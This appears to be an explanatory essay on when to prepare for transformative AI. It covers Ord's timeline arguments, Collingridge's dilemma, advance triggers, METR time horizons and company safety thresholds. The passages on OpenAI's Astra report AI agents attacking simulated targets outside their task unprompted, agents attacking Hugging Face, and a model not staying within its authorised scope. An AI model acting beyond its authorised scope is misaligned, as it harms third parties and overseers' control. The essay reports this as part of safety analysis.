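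Ord thinks governments should do much more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, when the world will be least ready. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk neglect slower projects. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book still keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord decided there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

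Ord points out that this calculation leaves out the extra advantage direct work has today because fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later. That advantage is sometimes larger than the loss from arriving too late. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be her best option about half the time after she accounts for all this.

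A commenter on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on an early arrival of advanced AI. Another, on *Enough about AI timelines*, agreed that people plan too much around a median year but thought better forecasts would still be very useful. Ord addressed the first worry in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026. He said that people can specialise, with one researcher preparing for next year and another for 2040, provided that they don't all make the same bet. He also said that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

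A long wait would also change which plans make sense. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, and China may make its own advanced chips, partly in response to American export controls. Ord is wary of plans that depend on who holds power today. He also warns that if advocates keep naming years that pass without incident, the public may stop listening.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even someone who knew the date might not know what to prepare for. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

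One of his cases was lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding it in the 1920s, and manufacturers then designed engines for the fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Some doctors had objected from the start, so ignorance was only part of the problem.

Collingridge's dilemma supports both sides of the argument about waiting. Early rules for AI may be aimed at the wrong thing, and companies and armies that depend on the technology may resist late ones. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this, so he advised people to favour choices they could easily correct if they turned out to be wrong. For AI, that is a reason to start tracking where the most powerful chips are, so that a later government could restrict their use if it had to. It is a much weaker reason to write today's training methods into law. His advice can't be applied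 to an error that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to correct it.

### Naming a trigger in advance

A more direct remedy is to decide beforehand what will count as the signal to act. In 2015, a commenter on *Superintelligence 29* proposed this for researchers who thought safety work was premature, as Ng did when he compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. These researchers could say when the work would become worthwhile, such as when an AI passed some test of human-like performance, or when experts in a well-defined survey estimated that human-level AI was a certain number of years away. The commenter thought a sceptical researcher would give up little by doing this, though some might refuse because they didn't believe the danger would ever be real.

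Informal triggers for action have a bad record. According to AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people have at various times proposed chess, Go, conversation and art as signs that AGI was near. Machines then did these things, but people still didn't agree that it was. The page also gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a trigger that could work if enough people accepted it beforehand. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in 2025, and researchers continued to disagree. Some people saw the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a partial alarm because public attention to AI and work on its safety both grew a great deal afterwards.

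Yudkowsky argued that we should expect such disappointments because the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

"When AGI arrives" is a particularly bad trigger for action. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. From the valley, hikers can see exactly where it is and sensibly plan to rope together before entering it. But as they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't agree whether they are inside. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that existing systems already counted as AGI. Ord's own threshold was higher, but he accepted that the matter was debatable.

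Grace thinks people can build better alarms, since people had to build fire alarms too. She advises choosing measurable tests before anyone has a stake in the result, persuading some authority to endorse both the tests and the precautions, and publishing how close AI systems are to passing the tests. Someone who writes a rule for a distant emergency doesn't look frightened, and the people who later follow the rule can say they are only following it. This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, because if people have already decided what to do when a system passes a test, they needn't agree at that moment on what passing it means.

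Yudkowsky advised people who planned to start later to practise. Every six months, they should spend a couple of hours devising the best alignment scheme they could, do some useful work on it, and publish it even if it wasn't good enough. While raising money for MIRI, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later.

### A measure that ran out

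A trigger for action needs a measure that still works when the time to act comes. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has one of the best known. It estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

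A government that had set its trigger at 40 hours, or one working week, could not currently tell from this measure whether an AI system had reached it. Longer tasks would help, but they take time to design, and testers have to know how long skilled people need to complete them. These tasks would therefore need to be prepared before AI systems reach the trigger.

Rapid growth also means that a trigger must be set surprisingly low. Suppose danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours. Assuming steady growth, the table gives the time horizon at which the trigger should go off to leave enough time. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, while recent estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months.

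| Warning needed | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 years | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 5 years | 25 minutes | 18 seconds |

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double 15 times in five years. A five-year programme therefore has to begin when AI can only complete tasks about 33,000 times shorter than the dangerous length. If the dangerous length were a month of human work, the programme would have to begin when AI could complete 18-second tasks. Such an AI looks harmless, and few governments would begin a five-year programme because of it. Nobody knows which task length is dangerous, or whether growth will stay steady. But the faster AI improves, the less impressive it will look when slow measures need to begin.

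### What companies did at their own thresholds

AI companies have also set triggers for themselves. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its systems could do. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

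The change is defensible, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if every company pauses only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race, when they are all most tempted to cut corners. Such a trigger depends on what rivals do as well as on how dangerous the system is.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, with "Critical" above "High". In February 2026 the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it labeled Astra Critical, the first time it had given any model that label in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

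Because of the threshold, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Tests at the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the safeguards matter a good deal. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that, with some of OpenAI's protections switched off, a pre-release version attacked simulated targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent.

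But the threshold was of little use as a warning to anyone else. Less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first public doubt and the start of the release, and about seven months between High and Critical. A government that began a five-year programme at High would have finished it more than four years after Critical. OpenAI also wrote the thresholds, ran the process that applied them and decided what should follow.

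OpenAI's most drastic steps came after things had gone wrong. It paused some training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, after more trouble with its agents, it said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. So companies can stop, at least briefly, in response to a specific failure. This lends some support to Hanson's view that people deal with problems as they turn up, as long as the failures are small enough to survive.

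### Whether the moment has already come

In September 2026, several people who build AI said publicly that change was needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators whatever other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked for mandatory national safety rules.

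Ord goes further, and in July argued for a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because a pause suggests that development will restart by itself, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He accepts that a moratorium might provoke a backlash, or leave many companies just below the limit with stockpiles of chips, ready to race.

Others think it is too early to act, or that the idea is wrong. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the systems that now frighten people will never become superintelligent. President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, though the same day he and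 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The next day, New York's city council questioned people from the AI companies about the risks.

All of these people have interests at stake. Amodei and Altman might gain from rules that slow their rivals, and Zuckerberg might gain from having no rules. But most of them disagree about whether to slow AI down, which is a different question from whether to work on its safety. Zuckerberg's own example is a company that held a product back because of safety work. Someone can reject a moratorium and still think that the time for testing, research and contingency plans has come.

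Yudkowsky predicted that people would never be able to say AGI was close without fear of looking foolish. He now seems partly wrong, since the heads of leading companies say so publicly and competitors agree. He was right that the disagreement would continue. He also expected institutions that had ignored early signs to mishandle later ones, because an organisation competent enough to respond well would have started sooner. The Dutch are a counterexample, since they did too little about van Veen's warnings but built one of the world's best flood defences after the 1953 flood.

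### Which reasons for waiting have lapsed

In 2015, the main reason not to plan yet was that advanced AI seemed far away, and that reason has mostly lapsed. Ng spoke of hundreds of years, and Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who use a strict definition and give late dates, put the median at 24 years away, just within Etzioni's limit.

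The argument that nobody can study dangerous systems before they exist no longer fully holds. Researchers can now examine agents that break out of tests, which is much closer to the concrete detail Hanson wanted to wait for. The argument still applies to a superintelligence built in a way nobody has thought of yet, and if LeCun is right, any superintelligence will be built that way.

Better tools remain a good reason to put off some research. If AI systems will soon be able to run certain experiments cheaply, a laboratory that isn't short of time can postpone those experiments for a year or two. It should make sure it will still be able to check the results.

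Tools help less with measures that depend on people slowly accepting an idea. Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was giving up nuclear bombers. Somebody eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for the other side's spy planes to photograph. The idea was simple, but both governments first had to accept destroying weapons they had already paid for. Ord thinks an agreement on AI might need something similar for chips, and complains that many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it.
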